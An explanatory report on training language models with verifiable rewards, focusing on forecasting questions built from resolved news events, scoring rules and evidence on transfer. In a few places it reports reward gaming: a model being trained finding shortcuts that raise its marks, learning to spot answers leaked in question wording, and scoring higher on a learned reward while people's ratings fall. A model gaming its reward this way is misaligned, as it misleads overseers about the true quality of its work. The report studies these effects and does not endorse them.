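# Resolved Real-World Events as a Training Reward for AI Reasoning

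## What is a verifiable reward, and when is a question about the world resolved?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having a program check each of its answers against something fixed, such as a known result or a suite of tests. The training makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. Researchers first used it mainly on mathematics and computer code. In 2025 several groups began to use it on forecasting too, grading a model's prediction of an event against what happened. This section explains how a check becomes a training signal and what a question about the world needs before it has an answer to check against.

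### Learning from a checked answer

A language model picks each word with some randomness, so it can give different answers to the same question. Suppose it is asked what twelve pencils cost if three cost 40 cents. It makes eight attempts, each with some working and a final answer, and two reach the correct answer of 160 cents. A checking program ignores the working, compares each final answer with the answer key, and gives those two attempts a 1 and the other six a 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the working in the two successful attempts more probable and the working in the six failed ones less so. The model is never shown a worked solution or told where a failed attempt went wrong. Over many thousands of problems, habits such as rechecking a multiplication become more common because they appear more often in successful attempts.

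Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each attempt's mark with the average of its group. In the pencil problem the average is 0.25, so a correct attempt is 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below. The standard version divides these gaps by the group's standard deviation, 0.43, which gives about +1.7 and −0.6. These figures determine how strongly the algorithm makes each attempt more or less likely. Rare successes get larger figures. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) gives the example of a hard question on which 31 attempts fail and one succeeds. By the same formula, the success gets about +5.6 and each failure about −0.2. If every attempt earns the same mark, the gaps are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

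The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). The older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer and uses its predictions as the score. *Tulu 3* replaced that model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this reward is usually less noisy, but successes can be rare, and it measures only a narrow notion of quality that excludes tone, helpfulness and safety.

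Even a simple check can greatly improve a model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with 16 attempts per question, rewarding only a correct final answer and the required layout. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had described RLVR as the "de facto new major stage" in building a language model (quoted in Willison, 2025).

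### Why mathematics and code came first

The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run lasted 10,400 steps with 512 answers graded in each, or about 5.3 million in total. Only an automatic check can grade that many. For mathematics, a program reads the final answer from a set place in the response. For code, it runs the solution against test cases written in advance.

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, explains why this works so well: anyone with the answer key can check an answer to a competition problem immediately, however long the problem takes to solve. Making the key takes work only once, and each later check takes almost none. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at the same time, the score closely tracks the quality of the solution, and scores come in degrees rather than just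 pass or fail. Exam-style mathematics and code usually have all of these but the last.

Answers are harder to mark outside such tasks. Guo and colleagues concede that a dependable reward is difficult to build for writing, for instance, and that when a model does the marking instead of a fixed rule, the model in training may find shortcuts that raise its marks without improving its work. Much of what people use judgement for, such as interpreting a political crisis or assessing a company's prospects, has no answer key. Forecasting partly avoids this problem because the answer to a well-posed question about the future eventually becomes a matter of record.

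### When a question counts as resolved

A resolved question is about an event that was still in the future on a stated date and whose outcome has since become known. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example: whom will Ukraine's parliament confirm as the new prime minister by 17 July 2025? The question comes with a line of background (parliament is due to vote) and resolution criteria, which fix in advance what will count as the answer. In this case the answer is the full name in an official announcement from the Verkhovna Rada, the Ukrainian parliament, and it turned out to be Yulia Svyrydenko.

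That stated date is the question date, and the forecaster may not use any later information. Withholding that information is called time-masking. The question date affects how hard the question is. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy nominated Svyrydenko on 14 July 2025, so a forecaster on 15 July needed only to have read the news, while one in mid-June had little to go on beyond general knowledge of Ukrainian politics. Chandak and colleagues give their models no news articles from the month before an event, which would put the effective date for this question at about 17 June.

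A question's resolution date is the day its outcome is settled, which can be well before the question's deadline. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a question from December 2023 on whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft into orbit and return it by June 2024. The paper gives the resolution date as 14 March 2024 and the outcome as yes. *FutureSim* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, applies a stricter rule, setting the resolution date as the earliest day on which public evidence made the answer certain.

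Once a question is resolved, its answer does not change. Svyrydenko has since left office, and Euronews' *Ukrainian parliament appoints Serhii Koretskyi as prime minister* (2026) reports the appointment of her successor on 16 July 2026. But the question was about July 2025, so its answer is still Svyrydenko.

Unlike the pencil problem, a question about the world also needs a resolver to read the later evidence and declare the outcome. The resolver may be a person, a database or a language model. In the method of Chandak and colleagues, a language model takes the answer word for word from a news article, in this case a live blog in *The Guardian*, so the article is used in place of the parliamentary record named in the question's criteria. Another model then decides whether a forecast matches the answer, because the two may name the same person differently, as with "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey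 Everest Hinton".

For human forecasters, the main drawback is the wait, since, as Levy notes, a forecast about a distant election may take years to grade. Forecasts by language models can be graded sooner because a model's built-in knowledge comes from training text that stops at some date, called the knowledge cutoff. Anything after that date is still in the future for the model, even if the people training it already know what happened. Chandak and colleagues worked with Qwen3, a family of openly available models whose weights date from April 2025. Qwen3's training text cannot include the result of a parliamentary vote from that July, but the researchers can look up the result and grade the model's forecast immediately. The exact cutoff is often uncertain (when asked, Qwen3 models most often gave October 2023 or June 2024), so the team limited its final test to events after the models'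 release.

A question of this kind tests forecasting only if the model didn't learn the outcome in training. A model whose training text runs into 2026 may recall Svyrydenko's appointment instead of predicting it. *FutureSim* drew its test questions from events between 1 January and 28 March 2026 so that the events would fall after the newest models' training cutoffs. One of these events was the swearing-in of Balendra Shah as prime minister of Nepal.

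### Scoring a probability

A sensible forecast is usually a probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (f − o)², where f is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives Svyrydenko a 70% chance of being confirmed by 17 July. Parliament did confirm her, so the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it had not, the score would have been (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 on every question.

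The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Here the score is ln 0.7, or −0.36; if parliament had chosen someone else, it would have been ln 0.3, or −1.20. Higher scores are better, and the highest possible score is zero.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
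| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The Brier score and the log score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate. They differ in how they penalize confident errors. The Brier score is at most 1, but the log score falls without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty, so Levy cut off the training penalty at −5.

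Calibration is a property of many forecasts, not one. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of twenty events a 70% chance, about fourteen should happen. Levy plotted DeepSeek-R1's forecasts against outcomes and found that events it put at 60–70% happened only half the time, a gap of about 15 percentage points. About a fifth of its forecasts were in that band. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error, averages the gaps across bands, weighting each by its share of the forecasts, so this band alone would contribute 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being skilled. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.21, not much better than the score for always saying 50%.

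A forecast scored this way can be used in the same training loop as the pencil problem. Since the Ukrainian question asks for a name, Chandak and colleagues have the model give its best guess and a probability q that the guess is right. An adapted Brier score then gives 1 − (q − 1)² for a right name and −q² for a wrong one. Naming Svyrydenko at 60% scores 0.84, while a wrong name scores −0.36 at 60% and only −0.01 at 10%. The reward they finally adopted combines this score with one for plain accuracy, and GRPO compares the attempts within each group as before.

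### How the two kinds of check differ

A question about the world can't be graded until the event has happened, whereas a mathematics problem is ready to use as soon as it has an answer key. But questions about events that have happened since the model's training cutoff can be used without waiting, and grading them takes moments.

Scores are a less certain guide to quality in forecasting than in mathematics, because a good forecast can score worse than a bad one through luck. Levy gives the example of a die roll. The right probability for a six is one in six, but when a six comes up, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.69, while a reckless forecast of 100% gets a perfect 0. Forecasting therefore falls short on one of Wei's five properties, a close link between score and quality. It does better than mathematics on another, scores that come in degrees, because a probability can be slightly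 wrong.

The news is an attractive source of answers because it covers a wider range of subjects than a mathematics answer key, including elections, court rulings, company takeovers and epidemics, all subjects in which evidence is partial and sources conflict. Levy calls forecasting more general than mathematics and code but places it in a "gray zone of verifiability".

Researchers have different hopes for training on resolved events. Lee and colleagues want models that forecast as well as the best human forecasters, so better forecasts are enough for their purpose. Levy has the wider concern that nobody has made clear how even superhuman skill at easily checked mathematics and code would lead to general intelligence. To address that concern, practice on resolved questions would have to improve a model's reasoning on tasks that were not in its training, an effect known as transfer. The issue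 is whether resolved events are a large new source of reward for reasoning in general or only a good way to train forecasters.

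## Is reasoning training short of tasks with checkable answers?

The case for training on resolved events starts from a shortage. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, argue that RLVR depends on an immediate, exact check of each answer, which keeps it "confined to a narrow class of problems". Elections and court cases also have definite outcomes, they point out, only later. Levy's concern about the limits of mathematics and code points the same way. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

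1. RLVR improves a model's reasoning on tasks whose answers a program can check.
2. Such tasks lie mostly in mathematics and code.
3. Training on mathematics and code does not carry over enough to other subjects.
4. So further progress in other subjects needs new tasks with checkable answers.

The argument that there is a shortage depends mostly on the claim that reasoning skills don't carry over well from one subject to another. If practice at algebra also made a model better at judging legal disputes, developers wouldn't need checkable legal questions to train it on.

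### Does a checkable answer improve reasoning?

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems usually improves a model's accuracy, though the size of the gain depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two openly available models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Each model trained for 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step. Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, rose from 14.3% to 33.1% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Gemma-3-12B-IT, which its developer had already tuned to follow instructions, rose only from 25.9% to 28.4%.

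Part of the gain is that the trained model more reliably solves problems it could already solve. Cheng and colleagues also let each model try every problem 1,024 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. By this measure, Qwen solved 90% of the 2024 exam before training and 83% after. The exam has 30 problems, so the difference is two problems, and on the 2025 exam the trained model solved two more than the untrained one. The improvement was clearer on a planning task called BoxNet, from 34% to 51%.

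The team then compared the approaches the two versions of Qwen took to 240 questions, using 16 solutions per question from each version. The trained version used fewer approaches per question, averaging 2.66 against 3.24. About one in eight of its solutions took an approach that was missing from the untrained version's 16, but in such a small sample, some of those approaches may have been missing only because the untrained version rarely used them. This evidence suggests that the training mostly teaches a model which of its existing approaches to use.

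The record of RLVR is weaker in code than in mathematics. *LUMOS* (2026) finds no clear advantage on code for RLVR over supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), which trains models to pick the best of several candidate answers, also reports smaller gains in code than in mathematics and attributes this partly to the tests. A buggy program can pass a short list of tests, and a correct one can fail because of its formatting. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reports in a March 2026 entry in its *Notes* that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by AI agents that passed the tests in a standard benchmark. Models still learn from code, the second major source of checkable tasks, even though its tests are unreliable. This is mildly encouraging for resolved events,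 whose grades are noisy for a different reason.

### Where the checkable tasks are

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier paper on forecasting, observes that researchers mainly apply RLVR to problems with a deterministic answer that a program can verify at once. This is a fair description of practice, but it goes too far as a claim about which tasks exist. Mathematics is less checkable than its reputation suggests, and other subjects are not so far behind. Su and colleagues (2025), cited in Ball's *CAPE* (2025), found that 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their data had a single numerical answer that a simple rule could match, compared with 45.4% of questions from many subjects.

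Written proofs are the main gap in mathematics. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang et al., 2025) calls data unverifiable when no reasonably simple automatic procedure can verify the answer, a definition that covers proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Outside mathematics, General-Reasoner collected 230,000 training questions with reference answers from the web. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu et al., 2026), which reused the collection, describes it as mostly science and engineering, with smaller shares from business, economics and history.

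The people who wrote such questions already knew the answers. In economics, for example, an answer key can give the elasticity of demand in a worked example, but not whether the central bank will cut interest rates in March. Checkable tasks are plentiful for questions with textbook answers, but scarce where the evidence is incomplete and competent people disagree.

### How far does mathematics carry over?

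Cheng and colleagues tested both models on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six. Gemma, trained on the same problems, improved on four and got worse on ten. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
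| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse | Calling software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA | Reading comprehension | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval | Spotting fabrications | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

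The largest gain, in reading comprehension, is probably the least interesting. A version of Qwen that learned mathematics by imitation scored 1.6% on the same test, which looks more like a failure to answer in the expected format than a failure to read. The smaller changes, which include both gains and losses, are harder to explain this way. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but lowered its tool-use and instruction-following scores further.

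To explain the pattern, Cheng and colleagues split a response into two stages. Given a question x, the model picks a strategy z and then uses it to produce an answer y, so that π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z), where π is the model's probability. Training on some questions changes which strategies the model picks on similar ones. In the limiting case of the theory, the model uses only the strategies that had the most support from similar training questions, and the relative probabilities of those strategies stay the same as before training.

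Suppose that on some kind of question the untrained model writes equations 30% of the time, works through cases 20% of the time and weighs conflicting sources 50% of the time, and that mathematics training rewarded equations and cases equally but never rewarded weighing sources. In the theory's limit, the trained model writes equations 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60% of the time, works through cases 40% of the time and never weighs sources. Its chance of using a suitable strategy has doubled on questions that need equations and fallen from 50% to zero on questions that need sources weighed. Real training stops well short of this limit, and the proof assumes that training questions have no features in common. Still, the theory explains how training on the same 48,000 problems can make a model better at planning and worse at following instructions.

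Yin and colleagues ran a tighter comparison on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They held the algorithm and the number of training questions (5,000) fixed and varied only the kind of question and reward. Training on mathematics with an answer check raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training problems contained almost no programming. The graduate-level science score stayed at 43.4%. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares replies to open-ended requests with another model's, the win rate rose from 4.3% to 29.9%.

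They then trained a model on open-ended chat requests with no answer key. A reward model, the preference predictor used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored the responses. The chat-trained model had a win rate of 61.2% on AlpacaEval. More surprisingly, it nearly tied with the model trained on mathematics with an answer check, scoring 79.2% against 79.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The mathematics-trained model had a modest lead only on the harder AIME problems, 14.3% to 11.7%.

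Two further results from the same experiments count against the scarcity argument. Most of the gain in mathematics and code came from the first 1,000 training questions, so a model of this size hardly lacked problems. Checkable questions from many subjects also did not do much more than mathematics alone. With 5,000 of them, the science score fell to 38.9% and the AlpacaEval win rate reached 35.1%. General-Reasoner, trained on all 230,000, raised the science score to 50.0%, but its AlpacaEval win rate was 30.3%, about the same as after 5,000 mathematics problems. Performance on open-ended requests improved more with a reward based on the whole reply. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because these are small models and the judge may share some of the reward model's preferences. Still, the experiment shows that training in other subjects doesn't necessarily require checkable answers.

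Mathematics is also a lenient test of transfer, because training in other subjects improves math scores unusually easily. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained the same base model separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, and all four kinds of training raised the MATH500 score. Science benefited partly from training in other subjects, while scores on logic and puzzles barely improved unless the model trained on them directly.

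Transfer between mathematics and code is also uneven. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, training models to choose between mathematical solutions also improved their choices between programs, but training on programs did little for mathematics. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) suggests why transfer is so often partial. It trained models on artificial tasks and then tested them on mathematics. The models kept a tendency to work out the structure of a problem first, but they still needed practice in the subject itself to carry out the steps accurately.

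The claim that training on mathematics and code does not carry over enough to other tasks is roughly right, although mathematics training does carry over substantially to code. But the chat experiment casts doubt on the conclusion that weak carry-over creates a need for new checkable tasks.

### Is the shortage slowing anything down?

AI models made very fast progress in 2026, which would be surprising if checkable tasks were severely scarce. In mathematics they moved from contest problems to famous open ones. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) mentions in passing the OpenAI model that "solved NS", apparently the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Such results are weak evidence about other subjects, however, because mathematics has the best checks of all. A program can determine whether a proof written in the formal language Lean is valid,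 and Ball notes that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used this check as its reward.

METR's work is more informative because it covers both tasks with checkable answers and tasks that require judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. On mostly software tasks, this horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. They do less well on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical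 arguments.

The scarcity argument predicts this pattern. But the gap is in how well models currently perform, and Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on the hard-to-score tasks too. The argument depends more on whether the gap is widening than on whether it exists, and we can't tell that from two evaluations on which models still do badly.

The gap looks larger on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Poor transfer from tidy, checkable tasks could produce a gap like this, but so could unclear instructions and knowledge that only insiders have. The benchmark horizons are also extrapolations.

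Some of the unevenness in AI progress may come from what developers choose to train on. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, examined four measures of AI progress and found that three sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, WeirdML V2, did not. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and has a good automatic check. Epoch AI suggests that progress there may not have sped up because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of setting. If that is right, a wider supply of checkable tasks would not by itself remove this source of unevenness.

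Progress in pretraining, which needs no answer keys, has also sped up. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Its log-perplexity is the average negative log of the probability it gave to each actual next token, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. The annual drop in perplexity itself went from about 2% to about 14%.

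How much this offsets the shortage depends on where a model's ability comes from. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, holds in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods of building AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from prediction. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning, which comes later, teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things. If Pachocki is right, models can still improve a great deal in a subject without checkable tasks, because better prediction improves their performance in every subject.

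*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) estimated that openly available reasoning models improve 52% as fast at constant perplexity as the best open models do overall, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%. On that estimate, roughly half of the progress comes from everything outside pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure holds for the leading closed models. The burst in pretraining may also be temporary. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, which would produce the same kink in the curve.

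Anthropic's internal research provides one more hint that training tasks are not severely scarce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a METR review which concluded that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The review observed no bottleneck, and a severe lack of training tasks ought to have shown up as one. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

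The 2026 record shows rapid progress despite an uneven supply of checkable tasks. The supply may affect which abilities develop first, but it has not held back the field as a whole.

### Rival ways of making a reward

Forecasting is also one of several proposals for widening the supply of training tasks. Several groups have built rewards for subjects that lack an exact check, and most of these rewards start with an answer someone has already written.

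The most direct approach is to replace the matching rule with a small language model that compares a final answer with a reference, much as Chandak and colleagues do when they mark forecasts. Ball reports that Su and colleagues tried this in medicine, chemistry, economics and education. Different models mostly agreed on whether an answer matched an expert's reference, and a verifier with 7 billion parameters was reliable enough to use in training. General-Reasoner's verifier is smaller, at 1.5 billion. Yin and colleagues use a version of it that awards 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and takes off half a point if it can't find a final answer. These verifiers make existing answer keys more usable, but they don't produce keys for questions that experts have yet to settle.

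Another approach replaces the verifier with a measure of how likely the model's own reasoning makes the reference answer. VeriFree (2025) does this, and so does JEPO, the method of Tang and colleagues. One of their examples asks which value of c gives the circle x² − 10x + y² + 6y + c = 0 a radius of 1. After the model writes out its reasoning, the algorithm computes the probability that the model would then give the reference answer, 33. That probability is very high if the reasoning correctly reaches (x − 5)² + (y + 3)² = 34 − c, and low if it contains a sign error. The logarithm of the probability is the reward for the reasoning, and a second part of the update raises the probability of 33 directly.

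Ideally, JEPO would maximize the log of the right answer's average probability over all the chains of reasoning the model might write. That is hard to optimize, so the basic version maximizes the average of the logs, which is never larger. If two equally likely chains give the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ideal quantity is ln 0.5, or −0.69, and the substitute is −1.20. Averaging the probabilities from several chains before taking the log narrows the gap.

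On ordinary mathematics problems JEPO does as well as RLVR, and it can also train on proofs, where RLVR has no answer to check. On proofs it beats supervised fine-tuning, as measured by the probability the model assigns to the reference proof. A model could improve on that measure without writing more correct proofs, and a valid proof by a different route would earn little credit. JEPO also still needs a reference proof. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-to-Verification*, similarly object that VeriFree relies on already having verifiable data.

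The reference answer can also be any passage of ordinary text. The model reasons, predicts how a document continues, and earns a reward if its prediction matches the real continuation. No other supply of checkable tasks is as large. But most continuations are either obvious, like the "of" after "in spite", or arbitrary, like the surname of a minor character, so reasoning seldom helps. This training also takes a lot of compute, since the model may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning to be graded on a single one, whereas pretraining grades every token in a passage at once. Answering a forecasting question is much the same exercise, except that somebody has already picked out a continuation worth reasoning about.

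Yuan and colleagues make their questions from documents instead. A language model reads a collection of texts, extracts the things they mention and the relations between them, and links these into a network. The system then takes a chain of three linked items, hides one and turns the rest into a sentence with a gap. From a text on rice farming it might produce "The fungus ____ causes rice blast, which farmers control with tricyclazole", and a simple rule can check whether a model's answer matches *Magnaporthe oryzae*.

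The system also grades the reasoning. For each question, one model writes a checklist based on general criteria adapted from the scoring guides for American Advanced Placement courses, and a second model checks the reasoning against each item. The reward gives 6 points for the right answer, up to 0.75 for the correct layout and up to 1 for the share of the checklist that the reasoning satisfies. A wrong answer earns no checklist points, which stops the model being trained from earning them with plausible but empty reasoning.

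The team applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B, using 20 to 40 megabytes of text for each of three fields. Compared with the developer's instruction-tuned version, average scores rose from 69.1% to 78.1% in agriculture, from 79.0% to 83.0% in medicine and from 66.3% to 68.5% in law. The score on a school arithmetic test fell by about three points. These are useful gains from text that is so easy to obtain. But a gap-filling question rewards a model for knowing what a document states, which is a different skill from deciding how a court should weigh two precedents. The score on LawBench, the specialist benchmark among the three law tests, rose by less than half a point.

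Checklists can also work without an answer key, as rubrics that a model applies to a whole response. Ball credits this approach for the success of DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), which used verifiers trained on explicit criteria for valid proofs. It solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90.

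Ball believes most tasks that seem subjective become objective once someone specifies the context. In his test, five annotators reviewed 500 model outputs. They agreed only moderately on whether a response was good medical advice (a kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement rose to 0.73 when they were asked whether it recommended only approved drugs and flagged dangerous combinations, and to 0.98 when they ran a coded policy and reported its verdict. The 0.98 is unsurprising, because the annotators were all reporting the result of the same program. Agreement also doesn't show that a policy captures good advice. Ball himself cites research in which a model's score from a learned reward kept rising while people's ratings of its work fell. Turtel and colleagues add that a model judge works from the same information as the model it evaluates, so it can pass on its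 own blind spots.

The last source of tasks is the purpose-built environment, such as a game or a simulated workplace, which can generate new tasks for as long as it runs. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares games with the usual training subjects, mathematics and code. It trains one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on each of the three, then tests all the copies on the same set of reasoning puzzles. During training, the mathematics copy improved quickly and then levelled off, while the code copy, which had only 100 problems, improved more slowly and erratically.

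Skills learned in games may not transfer to other tasks. In *When Domains Interact*, training on puzzles helped mathematics less than training on any other subject did. Realistic environments have a different problem, which is that they allow too few attempts. Interconnects' 2025 essay *What comes next with reinforcement learning* points out that reinforcement learning needs many tries at similar problems, and that harder, more lifelike tasks allow fewer of them. For example, a scientific experiment that takes a week to give a result can't supply millions of graded attempts.

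### How much of the shortage remains

There is a shortage, but it is much narrower than the numbered argument implies. Mathematics problems are not scarce, and verifier models and gap-filling questions extend the supply to any subject with reliable books. For tone, helpfulness and other matters of taste, where answer-checking is weak, reward models already work better. Tasks that require a judgement from incomplete and conflicting evidence, and that can be graded without relying on another model's opinion, are still hard to find. Work such as METR's evaluation-design task suffers from this shortage.

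Resolved events fit that description closely, which is the best reason to take them seriously as training material. But scarcity alone doesn't show that they would help. Yin and colleagues found that moving from mathematics to checkable questions in many subjects could lower the science score, so a new supply of tasks has to be judged by its training results. The case would be stronger if a forecasting run improved judgement on tasks other than forecasting, and if there were evidence that a rubric or a reward model could not have done the same with fewer resources.

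## How is a past event turned into a training task?

Turning a past event into a training task requires a question dated before the event, the information a forecaster could have had on that date, and an answer. Chandak and colleagues automated the steps from news article to finished task and named the collection OpenForesight. Their question about Ukraine's next prime minister came from a *Guardian* live blog of 17 July 2025. They used it to compare training methods rather than for training, but created it through the same main steps as the training questions.

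### From a news article to a question

The articles come from Common Crawl News, a public archive of news pages whose copies don't change after they are saved. Searching the web for old articles would be easier, but a publisher can update a story after the event, and a search engine may rank a page highly because of what happened later. Some outlets, including Reuters and the Associated Press, don't allow the archive to copy their pages. The training articles came from *Forbes*, CNN, the *Hindustan Times*, Deutsche Welle and *The Irish Times*.

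A language model reads each article and writes up to three questions, each with a line of background, resolution criteria and an answer. Its instructions require each question to be forward-looking and to make sense without the article. The answer, such as "Yulia Svyrydenko", must appear word for word in the article, be at most three words long and not be a number. It must also concern something that has already happened, not a plan or an estimate.

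A second model checks each question against the article. It most often rejects a question because the article doesn't settle the answer beyond dispute, but it also rejects questions that ask about the past or have more than one right answer. If several questions remain, it keeps the one whose outcome would matter to the most people, so each article yields at most one task. Some weak questions still get through. One asks which former governor of the Bank of England a *Guardian* piece about the 2007–08 financial crisis will name, which requires predicting what a newspaper will print rather than a real-world event.

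The second model then looks for wording that gives away the answer. If the criteria for the Ukrainian question had asked for a full name "such as Yulia Svyrydenko", the model would have replaced her name with an invented one. Finally, a simple text search discards any question that still contains its own answer.

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three sets of questions. Training on 30,000 unedited questions made the model a worse forecaster, perhaps because it learned to find the answer in the wording. Training on the same number of edited questions made it better, and training on only 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it most.

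Searching a question's text for the answer won't find hints that don't contain it. The background to the Ukrainian question mentions that parliament is due to vote on a new prime minister, which few people reading the news in mid-June 2025 would have expected. Another of the team's questions asks what name the new pope will take when he is elected on 8 May 2025, which reveals the date of the election. Hints like these are hard to avoid when the writer already knows the outcome.

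### From a question to a reward

The program next sets the resolution date, which determines what information to hide. It uses the date proposed by the question-writing model or the article's publication date, whichever is earlier. For the Ukrainian question, both are 17 July. The resolution date can be too late when an article reports old news. If a story published on 20 March describes a deal signed on 3 March, and the model misses the earlier date, the resolution date will be 17 days late. The team leaves a month between the last permitted article and the resolution date, which protects against an error of that size.

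The system splits a million archived articles from 60 outlets into short passages and retrieves the five closest in meaning to the question, all from before the month-long gap. During training, it shows the model between zero and five of these passages, so that the model learns to handle weak or limited evidence as well as good evidence. The model makes several attempts at each question, each time reasoning about the passages and giving a name and a probability. The system then grades each attempt as before.

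Training with this reward made the model less confident in a wrong forecast about US tariffs. The question was which country would face a new 25% tariff by 30 July 2025, and the answer was India. Before training, the model saw an article about a 25% tariff on Samsung phones and answered South Korea with 85% confidence, which scored −0.72. After 800 training steps, it answered China with 30% confidence. This was also wrong, but it scored −0.09 because the confidence was lower.

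### Keeping the predictor and the resolver apart

Turtel and colleagues avoid hindsight by writing the question before consulting any later source. A model uses only news articles published by a cutoff date to write a yes/no question that later events should settle. For example, the model could have written a question about whether parliament would confirm Svyrydenko by 18 July 2025 if the cutoff was 15 July, but it would have had no reason to do so with a cutoff in mid-June.

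Two models then handle each question. The predictor is the model in training, and it receives nothing published after the cutoff. The resolver, Gemini-2.5-Flash, uses later news to determine whether the event happened. It has no access to the predictor's forecasts or reasoning, and it doesn't change during training. The team discards any question that the resolver can't settle with high confidence.

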